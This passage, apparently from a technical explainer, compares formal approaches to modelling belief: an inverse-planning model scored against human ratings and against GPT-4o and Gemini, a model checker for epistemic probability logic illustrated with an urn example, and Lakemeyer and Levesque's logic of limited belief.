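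The rest of the model infers the player's goal and beliefs from the player's moves. It assumes that the player plans sensibly given that goal and those beliefs, and updates the beliefs after opening a box. It then compares every combination of goal, initial beliefs and box contents by how well each one explains the moves. If the player walks away from box 3, "The player believes that box 3 is empty" becomes more probable. If the player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, it becomes less probable, because the player may have only thought that box 2 was more promising. People's ratings changed in the same way.

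Across both kinds of sentence, the model's scores correlated with the average human ratings at r = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A simplified version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were reached 0.10, and one that assumed the player moved towards the gem without planning to fetch keys reached 0.40. Among general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o reached 0.52 when given pictures, a written account of the moves and other people's ratings as examples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23. Both date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to current AI models. Ying and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same ratings, which favours their model, but the correlation was still 0.71 when they chose the thresholds to make the fit as bad as possible.

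Each rating is the viewer's probability that the player's probability exceeds a threshold. But only the player's probability appears in the language. Its belief words apply only to statements about keys and boxes, so it has no sentence for "the player thinks that another player thinks the key is in box 1".

Ying and colleagues avoid sampling errors in this part of the model by checking every combination, between 120 and 5,940 in each scene. To keep the list short, they allow only beliefs that divide probability into thirds. With five possible arrangements of the boxes, there are 35 such beliefs. A second player with beliefs about both the boxes and the first player's beliefs would have to divide probability among 5 × 35 = 175 combinations, which can be done in thirds in 908,600 ways. A third player with beliefs about all of this would have more than 10¹⁹ possible beliefs, too many to check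 one by one, though the code would need little change.

### Checking a sentence in a listed model

A model checker takes a model and a sentence and finds the states where the sentence is true. *Implementation of Model Checking for EPL* (2013) documents one for epistemic probability logic, whose sentences can combine several agents' probabilities and nest them to any depth. The logic's grammar, unlike Fagin and Halpern's, allows different agents in a single inequality, so it can express "Ann is more confident of rain than Bob". The model lists the states, says which states each agent can't tell apart, and gives each state a positive weight for each agent. To compute an agent's probability for a sentence, the checker takes the states the agent can't tell from the actual one and divides the weight of those where the sentence is true by the total weight of all of them.

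In one of the report's examples, urn U contains one black marble and two white ones, and urn V contains one black and one white. Ann picks an urn without revealing which. Bob draws a marble from it without showing it to anyone. Carol sees neither Ann's choice nor the marble.

| State | Weight | Ann's probability for black | Carol's probability for black |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, black | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
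| U, white | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| V, black | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| V, white | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 |

"Ann gives black at least 1/2" is true in the two V states, which have total weight 1/2, so Carol gives it a probability of 1/2. If Bob has drawn a black marble, he can't tell the first state from the third. If all the agents use these weights, he then gives the sentence a probability of (1/4) / (1/6 + 1/4) = 0.6.

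The program calculates with fractions, so it can recognise a probability of exactly 1/2, which the sampling method could not. The undecidability that comes with quantifiers does not arise either, because it concerns truth in all models and the program checks one finite model. The program is limited by the length of the list. There are about four trillion combinations of two five-card poker hands from one pack, and researchers return to sampling for problems of that size.

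Programs with nested queries can also be checked exactly. *Reasoning about Reasoning* uses a model checker called POPACheck to compute the probability that the two friends in the café game settle on the more popular café.

The epistemic probability logic also defines knowledge as probability 1. This works here, unlike in type spaces, because every state has positive weight and an agent never rules out the actual one, so whatever has probability 1 is true. As a result, the models can't represent a case where Ann is wrongly certain that Bob's phone is dead.

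### Beliefs that take effort to reach

All these methods assume that an agent has already drawn every logical conclusion from her beliefs. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026), in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, drop this assumption and replace the single belief operator with a series B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, where the number measures how much reasoning the agent has done.

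Suppose Ann has been told that Bob will take an umbrella if he reads the forecast, and that he will take one if he doesn't. It follows that he will take an umbrella. At level 0, Ann believes both premises but not the conclusion. Lakemeyer and Levesque achieve this by adding states in which a sentence can count as both true and false. In a state where "Bob reads the forecast" counts as both and "Bob takes an umbrella" is false, both premises still count as true. Level 1 removes certain states that depend on such double values, and Ann then believes that Bob will take an umbrella. Each level matches one round of resolution, a rule that combines "p or q" with "not p or q" to give "q". Every conclusion that follows from her information appears at some level.

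The 2026 paper extends these levels to Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs. At each level she is introspective, so at level 0 she believes that she does not believe the conclusion at level 0. But at level 0 she has no view about whether she believes it at level 1, because finding out would take reasoning she hasn't done. She doesn't even believe "either I believe it at level 1 or I don't". If her information consists of many short sentences, then for any fixed level and sentence, a program can decide whether she believes that sentence at that level, and its running time grows only polynomially with the amount of information.

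Requiring Ann's beliefs to be consistent would remove the advantage. If a sentence followed from her information, and only then, she could be sure at level 0 that she would never believe its negation at level 1. She could therefore answer every question of propositional logic without effort from her beliefs about her future beliefs, and no known method answers them all quickly.

The three formal languages differ in what they can describe:

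| Statement | Ying and colleagues | Epistemic probability logic | Lakemeyer and Levesque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann thinks rain more likely than snow | yes | yes | no |
| Ann gives at least 0.4 to Bob's giving rain at least 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Ann is certain of rain, but it stays dry | yes | never true | yes |
| Ann believes the premises but has not drawn the conclusion | no | no | yes |

Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic has one agent and no probabilities, so none of the three languages can state "Ann thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Bob hasn't worked it out yet". The depth limit in a nested query doesn't solve this, because it only restricts how many times Ann and Bob think about each other. At every depth, each of them still draws all the consequences of what they have been told.
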